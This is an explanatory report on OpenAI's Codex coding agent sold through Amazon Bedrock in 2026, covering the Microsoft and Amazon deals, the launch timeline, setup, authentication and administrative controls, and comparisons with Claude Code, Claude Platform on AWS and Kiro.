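# OpenAI's Codex on Amazon Bedrock and the enterprise coding-agent market in 2026

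## Background: coding agents, Amazon Bedrock and the OpenAI deal

Codex is a coding agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Amazon Bedrock is a service that lets customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, use AI models from many companies under one account. AWS and OpenAI made Codex available through Bedrock as a limited preview on 28 April 2026 and for general use on 1 June. A customer's developers run Codex on their machines, OpenAI models on Amazon's servers process the requests, and the cost appears on the customer's AWS bill. Until 27 April, Microsoft was the only cloud company with the right to sell OpenAI's leading models.

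### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands over many steps to finish a software task. A language model chooses the steps, and an ordinary program called a harness gives the model tools, runs its commands and feeds the results back.

Suppose a developer types that invoice totals are wrong for Canadian customers and asks for a fix. The harness sends the model that instruction, a description of the available tools (search the code, open a file, edit it, run a command) and any notes the team keeps about the project. The model usually responds with a tool call, a short structured text that gives the name of a tool and its inputs, such as a search for the word "tax". The model only produces text, so the harness runs the search on the developer's machine, adds the result to the conversation and sends a new request. Later calls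 may open a file, then change three lines, then run the tests. If a test fails, the harness sends the error message to the model, which responds with another edit. The loop ends when the model replies with a plain message and no tool call, or when the developer interrupts.

Autocomplete, the older kind of coding assistant, has no such loop. It makes one request to predict the next few words or lines at the cursor, which the developer then accepts or rejects. It doesn't run anything or check whether its suggestion worked.

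Each turn of the loop requires inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Suppliers usually bill inference by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a short word or part of one, and they count both input and output. Many model interfaces are stateless, so the server keeps nothing between requests and the harness must resend the whole conversation each time. Over such an interface, an agent that takes forty steps sends the opening instruction forty times, along with a growing record of files and test results, so agents use far more tokens than autocomplete.

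The harness and the model can run in different places and come from different suppliers. When it announced the preview, OpenAI (2026) described Codex as its "frontier coding harness and product suite" and said customers could now power it with OpenAI models served from Bedrock. The program stays the same but sends its model requests to Bedrock.

### Bedrock and the case for buying through a cloud supplier

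Bedrock gives customers one interface, one bill and one set of controls for models they would otherwise have to buy from separate suppliers. When OpenAI joined, Amazon (2026) listed Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Cohere and Amazon itself among the developers on the service. According to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that he expects six to eight comparable leading models to coexist within two or three years, and most companies to use several of them. That gives Amazon a commercial reason to offer models from many developers, including OpenAI.

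Codex on Bedrock appeals to buyers mostly because companies that already run their systems on AWS have done much of the paperwork. A bank or drug company that takes on a new software supplier typically has to negotiate a contract, review the supplier's security, settle where data may go and set up billing, which can take months. OpenAI made this convenience its main argument at general availability, and called security, compliance, procurement and billing processes one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI. Developers sign in with their existing AWS credentials, and administrators can apply their existing access rules, private network connections and activity logs.

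Large AWS customers often agree to a committed spend, an amount they contract to spend over a period, usually in return for discounts. If their ordinary computing won't use up that amount, they can put the difference towards Codex without finding a new budget. According to *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available* (2026), HKU SPACE's repost of Amazon's announcement, Codex usage counts toward existing AWS commitments. In April, OpenAI had said slightly more narrowly that "eligible customers" could do this.

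Both companies profit from this argument, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that buyers do behave this way. Anthropic received about 44% of its revenue through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to its prospectus, as reported in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). The figure covers every use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, not only coding. The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), so it must have fallen below 44% in the third quarter.

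### From Microsoft's exclusive rights to the April 2026 agreement

OpenAI could not sell this way earlier because of its contract with Microsoft, its partner since 2019. The two companies rewrote that contract on 28 October 2025. Microsoft then held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and kept what OpenAI (2025) called "Azure API exclusivity" until the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Azure is Microsoft's cloud, and an API lets other software send requests to a model. OpenAI could put non-API products on any cloud, but API products it developed with third parties had to stay on Azure. OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing capacity.

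That last concession allowed OpenAI to use AWS as a supplier, but not yet as a sales channel. Six days later, on 3 November, OpenAI (2025) announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS. OpenAI rents Amazon's servers to train its models and run ChatGPT, but the contract gave AWS customers no new access to those models. At the time, the only OpenAI models on Bedrock were open-weight ones, whose trained parameters OpenAI publishes for anyone to run.

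On 27 February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI expanded its AWS contract by $100 billion over eight years, including about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. AWS became the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. The companies also planned a "Stateful Runtime Environment" on Bedrock, a service that would keep an agent's context and memory between requests.

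Microsoft's contract with OpenAI probably influenced the choice of the word "stateful". In a joint statement with Microsoft published the same day, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for stateless OpenAI APIs. Any stateless calls arising from a collaboration with a third party, "including Amazon", would run on Azure. On a plain reading, AWS could sell a new kind of agent service but still could not offer ordinary request-and-response access to OpenAI's models on its own servers.

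The boundary did not hold for long. In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon over the deal, a report that Reuters relayed in Profit's *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). Microsoft did not sue, as the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) later noted. It renegotiated, and on 27 April Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published identical summaries of the new terms. Several of them bear directly on sales through AWS:

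- OpenAI may serve all its products to customers on any cloud.
- Azure gets OpenAI's products before other clouds do, except where a product needs capabilities that Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support".
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before but up to a total cap. The payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress.
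- Microsoft stops paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

Microsoft gave up its exclusivity in exchange for an end to its own payments to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). The Azure-first clause requires releases to come to Azure first but sets no minimum delay before they reach other clouds. It had little effect on the first launch, since Bedrock customers in the preview got GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, the week after its debut.

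Because of the revenue share, Microsoft may earn money when a customer buys Codex from Amazon. The companies did not publish the percentage or the cap. Quartz (2026) gave the rate as 20%, citing a source who had spoken to CNBC. In February, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the arrangement "has always included" revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. They did not repeat that statement in April, but the April terms do not exclude such revenue. If it is still included and the rate is 20%, Microsoft receives $20 of every $100 of OpenAI's revenue from Bedrock until the total reaches the cap. It is also unclear how much of a customer's Bedrock bill counts as OpenAI's revenue, because AWS presumably keeps a part.

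### Amazon's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Amazon paid $15 billion of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026 and promised the remaining $35 billion once OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares in the United States. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) reproduces the terms from Amazon's quarterly filing, including Amazon's right to buy the remaining shares at any time. Amazon used that right to invest $13.7 billion during the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion soon after, according to a notice from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*.

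*Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) reported in August that the completed investment gives Amazon about 5% of OpenAI. Neither of the original conditions had been met by then. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* (张) cites people familiar with the matter, who told the Financial Times that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI had settled with Microsoft. If that account is right, Amazon valued the freedom to sell OpenAI's models on AWS more than the milestones in the contract.

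Amazon owns a larger share of Anthropic than of OpenAI. Anthropic is OpenAI's main rival in this market and makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Lichtenberg reported that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic, worth about $161 billion at the offer price, when the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Amazon's shares have no voting rights. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if converted into shares, but it can convert them only while it owns 12% or less. By the end of June, Amazon had paid about $18 billion for its Anthropic holdings: $8 billion for convertible notes and $10 billion for preferred stock.

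Both developers are also large AWS customers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion there between May 2026 and April 2036, and OpenAI's two AWS contracts total $138 billion. Amazon therefore stands to gain whichever developer's agent a Bedrock customer picks, because it sells computing capacity to both companies, resells their products and owns part of each. It also sells its own Nova models. Anthropic's prospectus acknowledged that such overlapping roles create conflicts of interest, and warned that cloud providers might favour their own computing needs or those of competitors in which they have invested. OpenAI is in much the same position on Bedrock.

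### Launch timeline

AWS moved one day after the Microsoft settlement. SiliconANGLE's *AWS brings OpenAI’s AI models and Codex programming assistant to its cloud* (2026) describes it as the first of Microsoft's rivals to offer the models. The main dates since then, all in 2026, are these:

- **28 April.** AWS opened three limited previews: OpenAI's models on Bedrock, Codex on Bedrock, and Bedrock Managed Agents. The third is a separate service, set out in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026), which uses OpenAI's harness to run agents on AWS instead of on a developer's machine.
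- **1 June.** GPT-5.5, the older GPT-5.4 and Codex became generally available on Bedrock, a date recorded in AI Radar's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). OpenAI's announcement covered both AWS's commercial regions and GovCloud, the regions that AWS reserves for sensitive government work.
- **9 July.** AWS added the GPT-5.6 family: Sol for advanced reasoning and coding, Terra for everyday work and Luna for cheap, high-volume tasks.
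- **11 August.** Two services for cybersecurity work, Daybreak Red and Daybreak Blue, opened to eligible customers.
- **8 September.** GPT-6 Astra, at that point OpenAI's most capable model, became generally available on Bedrock, and customers could set Codex to use it.
- **29 October.** In its quarterly results Amazon (2026) listed GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol as further additions and reported that Managed Agents had moved to public preview.
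- **November.** OpenAI made ChatGPT Enterprise, its subscription for large organisations, easier to buy through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for other companies' software.
- **1 December.** At re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, on stage to announce a wider partnership, as Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS, OpenAI team up on cyber security*, reported. The new offers mostly concern security. They include access to GPT-6 Cyber and up to $25 million in AWS credits for customers in essential services, at $50,000 each, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026). Codex on Bedrock featured as an existing product. OpenAI (2026) also stated that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's, a comparison that covers all its models there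 and starts from a base of almost nothing.

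## How Codex runs on Bedrock

Codex runs locally, in a command-line program (the CLI), a desktop app or an editor extension, and sends only its model requests to Bedrock, without using OpenAI's own API, according to OpenAI's August 2026 help page *Use Codex with Amazon Bedrock*. The agent does not run inside the customer's AWS account, although Amazon's sales language can give that impression. In April Amazon offered companies Codex "within the AWS environments where they already operate at scale".

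The model runs on servers that Amazon operates for Bedrock customers generally, not in the customer's own account. The account handles identity, permissions and billing. The agent runs "locally", which means on whatever machine has Codex installed. A company can install the CLI on a virtual machine rented from AWS, so that the agent runs in AWS too, but the company has to set up and secure that machine itself.

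AWS's controls therefore apply once a request reaches Bedrock. Codex's settings and any controls the company already has on its laptops govern the rest.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a test of a date-parsing function fails and a developer asks Codex to fix it. Codex reads its settings file, finds that Bedrock is the model provider, looks for AWS credentials and builds the first request. AWS has no part in these steps. It may have a record of the developer's login that morning, but it has received nothing about the code yet.

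Codex attaches proof of identity to the request and sends it over an encrypted connection to Mantle, the Bedrock endpoint that accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's Responses API. That API is an interface for models that use tools over several turns. AWS runs its own implementation, so Codex can work much as it does with OpenAI's servers.

AWS then checks that the credentials are valid, that this identity may use this model, and that the account is within its quota. If a check fails, the developer gets an error and the model never processes the prompt. If the checks pass, the model starts processing the prompt, and CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records the call. Vaughan's *Codex CLI on Amazon Bedrock*, one of several independent guides on a site devoted to Codex, lists the fields in that record as the caller's identity, the time, the AWS Region and the model. Those fields don't show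 what the developer asked for. A separate setting, the data retention mode, controls whether AWS keeps the prompt and the output.

The model will probably respond first with a tool call to run the failing test. On the laptop, Codex applies its approval rules, which may require the developer's consent, and its sandbox, which limits the files a command can change and whether it can use the network. AWS cannot block the command at this point, and CloudTrail does not record whether it ran.

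The test runs and prints an error. Codex adds the error to the conversation and sends a second request, so Amazon's servers process the error message and any source code in it. The model outputs a request for the parser's source file, Codex sends the contents, and the model returns an edit. Codex changes the file on the laptop and runs the test again. AWS repeats its permission check on every round trip. A file's contents stay on the laptop unless Codex reads the file or a command prints it.

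Once the test passes, the developer commits the change and perhaps pushes it to GitHub, without involving AWS. If the change later causes harm, CloudTrail can help investigators find out that an employee called a particular model eleven times in seven minutes. They need the laptop or the code repository to see the commands and edits.

Commands that call AWS themselves are an exception. If Codex runs a command that lists storage buckets or deploys a service, AWS checks it against the permissions of whichever credentials the command uses, and can log it for auditors like any other AWS activity. But a developer who starts Codex with an everyday AWS profile may also give its commands access to that profile, including any permission to change production systems. A separate role that can only call models reduces this risk, as long as Codex can't reach the developer's other credentials.

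### The settings file, models and Regions

Codex reads its settings from a file named `config.toml`, in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. A few lines are enough for Bedrock:

```toml
model = "openai.gpt-5.6-sol"            # which model to use
model_provider = "amazon-bedrock"       # send requests to Bedrock

[model_providers.amazon-bedrock.aws]    # settings for AWS itself
region = "us-east-2"                    # Ohio
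```

In the configuration file, Codex ignores the rest of a line after a # sign. A Region is a geographic group of AWS data centres. Codex works out the endpoint's address itself. Some published configurations are longer. For example, *GPT-5.6 on Amazon Bedrock* (Vaughan, 2026) sets the address and request format by hand, which Codex's built-in Bedrock provider makes unnecessary.

The configured Region must offer the chosen model, and it is easy to get this wrong. The sample file in OpenAI's *Configure Codex with Amazon Bedrock* pairs GPT-5.6 Sol with Oregon. When the GPT-5.6 models launched in July, Sol was available only in Northern Virginia and Ohio, according to Vaughan's list, while Terra and Luna were also available in Oregon. The guide's June edition paired GPT-5.5 with Oregon, but AWS's launch walk-through, *Get started with OpenAI GPT-5.5...*, gave Ohio as that model's only Region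 at launch. OpenAI tells readers to substitute a Region that has their model, but anyone who copied either sample unchanged on launch day would have got an error.

Model identifiers must also match exactly. By late summer OpenAI supported five models in Codex on Bedrock: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, with Sol as the recommended default. The June list also included two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI has since dropped. New models have reached Bedrock faster than OpenAI has revised its instructions. GPT-6 Astra arrived in September, and AWS had added GPT-6.1 Terra by 2 November.

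Not every model on Bedrock works in Codex, which needs the Responses API. Bedrock's older Runtime endpoints, which use different model identifiers, did not offer that API when Vaughan wrote in May. Claude, Llama and Amazon's Nova models did not support it either, so Codex could not use them. A company that wants to switch between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on Bedrock will probably need a second harness.

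Developers can also set how much reasoning a model does before it answers. AWS recommended starting GPT-5.5 at medium effort and setting a level explicitly for GPT-5.4, which defaults to "none". GPT-5.6 Sol has a "max" level, which Terra and Luna lack.

Built-in support for Bedrock arrived in Codex CLI version 0.124.0 on 23 April, five days before the public announcement (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI with Amazon Bedrock*). OpenAI now requires version 0.128.0 or later. AWS listed Visual Studio Code, JetBrains and Xcode at general availability, but OpenAI's set-up instructions cover only the Visual Studio Code extension, so teams that use JetBrains or Xcode should test the integration before a wide rollout. They can also run the CLI in a terminal beside any editor.

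### Signing in

Codex can authenticate to Bedrock in two ways. One is with a Bedrock API key, which the developer stores in the `AWS_BEARER_TOKEN_BEDROCK` environment variable and Codex sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use it until it expires or an administrator revokes it.

Codex can instead use the AWS SDK credential chain, the standard sequence of places where AWS software looks for credentials, such as environment variables, configuration files and single sign-on sessions. It uses those credentials to sign each request with Signature Version 4. Codex computes a signature from the request and a secret key, which never leaves the machine, and AWS repeats the calculation to check the signature.

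Codex looks for an API key first and uses the credential chain only if there is none. A forgotten key therefore overrides a valid single sign-on session, and OpenAI recommends checking for an expired or unintended key when set-up fails. The settings file must also give a Region when Codex uses an API key, whereas Codex can take the Region from AWS's own settings when it uses the credential chain.

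Single sign-on suits large organisations better than API keys, because each session belongs to a named person and expires automatically. Companies with their own login system can connect it through a helper program that fetches AWS credentials on demand. API keys are quicker to set up but harder to keep safe. Desktop apps and editor extensions may not receive environment variables set in a terminal, so OpenAI tells users to put them in a `.env` file, which leaves the key on disk in plain text.

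*Configure Codex*, a guide by engineers in New Jersey's state government, describes everyday use. An engineer logs in through single sign-on, checks which AWS account the session belongs to, starts Codex with a named profile and types `/status` to confirm that Bedrock is the provider. Most of the problems in the guide's troubleshooting table concern AWS rather than the agent: expired sessions, missing permissions, a model that is absent from the chosen Region, or old access keys that override the named profile and can charge work to the wrong account. The guide also includes the few lines of settings needed to switch Codex to Microsoft's Azure.

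The variable name `OPENAI_API_KEY` is likely to cause confusion. AWS tells developers who call the models from their own Python programs to put a Bedrock key in it, but OpenAI tells Codex users not to use it with Bedrock.

### What AWS administrators can control

Administrators use Identity and Access Management (IAM), AWS's permission system, to decide who may use which model. They could, for example, give contractors only the cheap Luna model and reserve Sol for a few teams. Vaughan offers a sample policy that permits calls to two named models, and suggests adding service control policies, which set limits across all of an organisation's accounts. The sample needs checking before use because it dates from the preview and grants the permission `bedrock:InvokeModel`, while Codex signs its requests for a service with a different name, `bedrock-mantle`.

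IAM governs only requests that reach AWS. If a developer removes the Bedrock lines from the settings file and signs in with a personal ChatGPT account, Codex sends requests directly to OpenAI, and AWS can't block or log them. A company that wants every request to go through Bedrock has to enforce this on its laptops or its network.

PrivateLink, which connects a customer's private network to AWS services without crossing the public internet, has a similar limit. Vaughan reports that it works with the Mantle endpoint. It protects only a laptop's model requests, and only while the laptop is connected to that private network, for instance over a VPN. If a command downloads a software package, that traffic takes the laptop's usual path. New Jersey's preferred settings let Codex edit files in the project folder and give its commands network access. This is convenient for installing packages but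 leaves the state to control those connections by other means.

Bedrock's guardrails, which filter prompts and outputs for unwanted content, may not apply to Codex. In April, Amazon listed them among the controls that OpenAI models on Bedrock inherit. But *Codex on Amazon Bedrock Goes GA* (Vaughan, 2026) describes guardrails as part of the Runtime path, which Codex does not use. A company that relies on guardrails, for example to keep personal data out of prompts, should test whether they work with Codex.

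At general availability, AWS promised to process all requests in the Region the customer selected. It has since added cross-Region inference, in which a request enters through one Region and AWS may process it in another. Canadian customers gained access to GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 this way, with processing in North America but not necessarily in Canada, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds cross-Region OpenAI model access for Canadian organizations* (2026). OpenAI's help pages on Codex give no instructions for cross-Region use. A Canadian company with strict rules on data location would need to check whether Codex can use cross-Region inference and where AWS would process its requests.

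Codex's availability in GovCloud is also unclear. OpenAI included GovCloud in its general-availability announcement, but AWS's launch instructions named only Ohio and Oregon. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds GPT-5.6 Cyber access in AWS GovCloud (US)* (2026) reported that AWS added the model to GovCloud in November through the Runtime endpoint. Codex depends on Mantle, so that launch doesn't show that Codex works in GovCloud. Government buyers should ask AWS to confirm that GovCloud supports Codex as well as the models.

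Customers have less control over speed. When demand is high, AWS queues requests instead of rejecting them. This prevents some errors, but an agent that makes forty requests for a task can be delayed on each one.

### Features missing from the Bedrock route

Codex lacks several features on Bedrock because they depend on services that OpenAI runs. OpenAI lists five as unavailable: image generation, voice transcription, the cloud plugin store, cloud management of settings and policies, and the cloud agents for review, security and web work. Its set-up instructions listed the same five in June and in late summer, although new models arrived in between. Some functions for finding tools are also missing.

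The cloud agents are probably the biggest loss for a large team. On the direct route, developers can request a review of a pull request (a proposed code change) by commenting "@codex review" on GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*, they can also ask for a security review, switch on automatic reviews and write their own review rules. With automatic reviews on, every change gets the same check. On Bedrock, developers can ask their local Codex to review a change, but the team has to rely on each of them to do it.

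A company can rebuild part of this itself by running the Codex CLI on the servers that automatically build and test each change, a set-up that Vaughan covers in his April guide. The company then has to write the integration, manage its credentials and decide what happens when a review fails. The same set-up can substitute for the web agents, which work on tasks in OpenAI's cloud while the developer's machine is off. Without it, a long job on Bedrock stops when the developer's laptop goes to sleep.

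Central management is the other serious gap. A company with several hundred developers has several hundred settings files, and an administrator cannot use OpenAI's cloud service to keep them consistent. One developer might use an approved model in a tight sandbox while another gives every command full access. Vaughan suggests a managed file, `requirements.toml`, which a company can distribute to its machines along with its other software.

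A company can also put a gateway between Codex and Bedrock. HKU SPACE's *Set up OpenAI ChatGPT Codex with LiteLLM on Amazon ECS* shows how to do this with LiteLLM, a program that forwards model requests to a provider. The gateway runs in the customer's own AWS account and gives administrators one place to control access to models, but the customer has to maintain and pay for a load balancer, containers and a database. The gateway cannot tighten the sandbox on a laptop, so a company may well need the managed file too.

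The limits on tools matter most to companies with many internal systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to outside tools such as issue trackers and databases. On Bedrock, Codex lacks MCP namespaces, which group related tools, and tool search, which lets a model look up tools as needed instead of receiving every description in advance. OpenAI warns only that MCP "may be limited", and during the preview Vaughan listed MCP as one of the two tool types that Mantle accepted. A team with two or three connections may notice little difference, but a bank with hundreds of internal tools would probably have to choose a small set for each project.

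Codex on Bedrock has no plugin store, so developers cannot install shared add-ons from OpenAI's catalogue, and a company has to distribute its own. It also lacks image generation, which will hardly affect people who work on databases or servers, but a web team that wants placeholder pictures will need another product. Developers who dictate their instructions, some because typing is painful, can use their operating system's dictation instead.

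It is less clear whether web search works. In Classmethod's *I tried Amazon Bedrock support for Codex CLI v0.124.0*, a hands-on test from April, Codex worked with AWS credentials alone, but only after the tester turned off its built-in search. OpenAI's later sample settings don't include that step, and its help pages don't list web search as either available or unavailable. Costs can also differ. In August, GitHub user apexethdev complained in *Native Bedrock Codex GPT-5.6 Sol lacks explicit cache controls* that Codex on Bedrock gave no direct control over prompt caching.

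OpenAI advises customers not to assume that Codex works the same way on both routes. A trial on the direct route is therefore an imperfect guide to what developers will get through AWS, especially if it included cloud reviews or many tools.

### Who provides support

OpenAI and AWS divide support by where the problem occurs. OpenAI handles Codex installation, settings, and the behaviour of the CLI, desktop app and editor extension. AWS handles credentials, permissions, model access, quotas, billing, Regions and failed Bedrock requests, and it holds the server logs. OpenAI suggests that developers take problems on the AWS side to their company's AWS administrator or to AWS Support.

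Some faults involve both companies. In the April search problem, for example, Codex included a type of tool that Bedrock did not accept. Bedrock returned an error, which the developer could fix only by changing a setting in Codex. A large customer will want its own staff to make the first diagnosis. Typing `/status` shows whether Codex is using Bedrock, and a small test request outside Codex with the same credentials, model and Region shows whether Bedrock is responding. If the test works and Codex still fails, the problem is probably in Codex or in how its requests differ from the test.

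### Bedrock Managed Agents

Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents runs both the agent and the model on AWS, which is how people often describe Codex on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*, the service combines OpenAI's models, the Codex harness and AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. It manages inference, memory and "skills", which are stored procedures for particular kinds of work.

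| | Codex on Bedrock | Bedrock Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harness runs | On the developer's machine | On AWS |
| Main use | A developer's own coding work | Agents that a company builds for its own purposes |
| Whose identity AWS checks | The identity behind the developer's credentials | The agent's own AWS identity |
| What AWS can log | Model requests, and any commands that call AWS | Every action of the agent, according to Amazon |
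| Status in early December 2026 | Generally available since 1 June | Public preview |

AgentCore, a broader product that works with any model and any agent framework, supplies the machines these agents run on by default. AWS says it runs each user session in its own isolated computing environment so that one user's data does not leak into another's session. It can check users through login systems such as Okta and Microsoft Entra ID, and it manages the credentials an agent needs for services such as GitHub. Its Gateway component turns a company's existing programs into tools that agents can use through MCP. AgentCore can also help agents find tools, which Codex on Bedrock does less well.

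An agent with its own identity is easier to restrict than one that works under a developer's login. A company could allow an agent only to read one repository and open pull requests there. If the agent misbehaves, administrators can withdraw its permissions without locking out an employee. The agent also keeps working when laptops are closed, so the service is suitable for long or scheduled jobs.

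Managed Agents took most of 2026 to reach outside developers. It appears to have grown out of the joint plan in OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026). On 10 September, while Managed Agents was still in limited preview, OpenAI released a similar service, the Agents API, on its own cloud. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) says that this service also uses the Codex harness and can keep agents running for days. About three weeks later, AWS opened a public preview of Managed Agents, which is built on a version of the Agents API that the companies had adapted to AWS.

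Managed Agents could replace some of what Codex loses on Bedrock. A company could use it to build an agent that runs entirely on AWS and reviews every pull request. But AWS sells it as a set of parts for building agents and does not describe a finished code reviewer, so the customer would have to connect GitHub, write the review instructions and test the result. It was still in preview when OpenAI described it at re:Invent on 1 December, and AWS can change it before general release. For now, a team that needs automatic reviews in production can either run the Codex CLI on its own build servers or buy the cloud agents directly from OpenAI.

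## Other coding agents sold to AWS customers

AWS bills for two main alternatives to Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro. Claude Code can use models that AWS runs on Bedrock or that Anthropic runs through a service called Claude Platform on AWS. Kiro can use models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin come from other companies and have looser ties to AWS.

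| Option | Where the agent runs | Models | How the customer pays | What administrators control | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on Bedrock | Developer's machine | OpenAI's | Bedrock usage | Model access through IAM; a settings file on each machine | Cloud agents, plugin store, central settings |
| Claude Code on Bedrock | Developer's machine | Anthropic's | Bedrock usage | Model access through IAM; guardrails; a managed settings file | Cloud agents, web search, central settings |
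| Claude Code through Claude Platform on AWS | Developer's machine | Anthropic's | AWS Marketplace | Model access through IAM; spending limits; a managed settings file | Cloud agents, GitHub Actions, central settings |
| Kiro | Developer's machine or the cloud | Anthropic's, OpenAI's and several open-weight models | Subscription with usage credits | Sign-in through IAM or single sign-on; usage and cost controls | Some of the newest models |

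### Claude Code on Bedrock

Claude Code works on Bedrock much like Codex does. The harness runs on the developer's machine, and Amazon's servers run the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock*, customers must first complete a form about the intended use, once for each AWS account, and AWS then grants access immediately. Developers choose Bedrock at Claude Code's login prompt, and a wizard finds their AWS profile, checks which Claude models the account can use and saves the settings.

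A company that accepts Claude Code's default settings on Bedrock gets a mix of new and old models. The main model is Claude Opus 5.5, but a developer who types the short name "sonnet" gets Sonnet 4.5, although Bedrock also offers Sonnet 5.5. Small background jobs, such as giving a session a title, also go to Sonnet 4.5. If the account can't use the default model, Claude Code switches to an earlier one and shows a notice, so teams with different AWS accounts may use different models. Anthropic therefore advises companies to specify exact model versions before a rollout.

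The defaults also affect where AWS processes code. Claude Code normally uses cross-Region inference. It first tries routes within the United States, Europe or Asia-Pacific for customers in those areas, and a global route for all other Regions, including those in Canada. Administrators can set a different preference, but Claude Code may use another route if the preferred one doesn't offer the model. A company with strict location rules should also use IAM to limit which routes its developers can call.

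The IAM permissions a coding agent needs depend on which Bedrock endpoint it uses. Claude Code normally uses the older Runtime endpoint but can also use Mantle, which Codex requires. Anthropic warns that permissions beginning with `bedrock:` do not cover Mantle, which requires `bedrock-mantle:CreateInference`. Vaughan's sample policy for Codex probably needs that permission too. The endpoints also offer different models. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, is on Runtime only, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*.

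Claude Code has an advantage for companies that filter prompts, because Anthropic documents how to apply Bedrock's guardrails to it. An administrator creates a guardrail in AWS and adds its identifier to Claude Code's settings, and Claude Code then sends it with each request. AWS has also added a way to divide Bedrock costs by IAM user or role, so finance teams can see who is spending the money. AWS gave Claude Code as an example.

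Claude Code loses features on Bedrock similar to those that Codex loses. Anthropic's *Availability by model provider* lists many features as available only to people who sign in with a claude.ai account, including cloud sessions, automatic code review, scheduled cloud tasks, the Slack integration and the Chrome extension. Bedrock customers also lack web search, a faster response mode, the analytics dashboard and settings managed from Anthropic's servers. Some of these features have partial substitutes. Claude Code can still fetch a web page if it has the address, and a company can run it in GitHub Actions or GitLab, services that run jobs automatically when code changes.

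Plugins remain available in Claude Code on Bedrock, unlike in Codex, and Anthropic lists no Bedrock-specific limits on MCP servers. A bank with hundreds of internal tools could probably connect them more easily to Claude Code than to Codex. Claude Code also reads a managed settings file whether it runs through Bedrock or another provider, so administrators can enforce a list of approved models by distributing that file to each machine.

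### Claude Platform on AWS

Claude Platform on AWS lets a company use Anthropic's own service through its AWS account. When it became generally available on 11 May 2026, AWS (2026) described itself as the first cloud provider to offer this. AWS checks the customer's identity and sends the bill, while Anthropic runs the models and processes the prompts. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that customers must accept Anthropic's commercial and data terms, which Bedrock customers may never have signed.

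The attraction of the Claude Platform on AWS is earlier access to new features. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* promised new features and test versions on the same day as on its own API, and said that usage counts towards AWS commitments. Bedrock follows its own release schedule. According to InfoQ (2026), Bedrock keeps data within AWS-managed infrastructure and offers AWS services such as guardrails, while the Claude Platform prioritizes Anthropic's tools and early access.

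Claude Code users gain less than this suggests. They get web search back but lose support for GitHub Actions. Cloud sessions and automatic code review remain unavailable because they require a claude.ai account, regardless of which company runs the model. AWS's description of a "native Claude Platform experience" is accurate for programmers who build on Anthropic's API, but it doesn't cover all of Claude Code.

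Claude Code can also cost more to run on either AWS route than on Anthropic's direct service. When a developer selects a Fable model on AWS, Claude Code searches the codebase with that same model. On the direct service, it uses Opus for those searches, which is cheaper.

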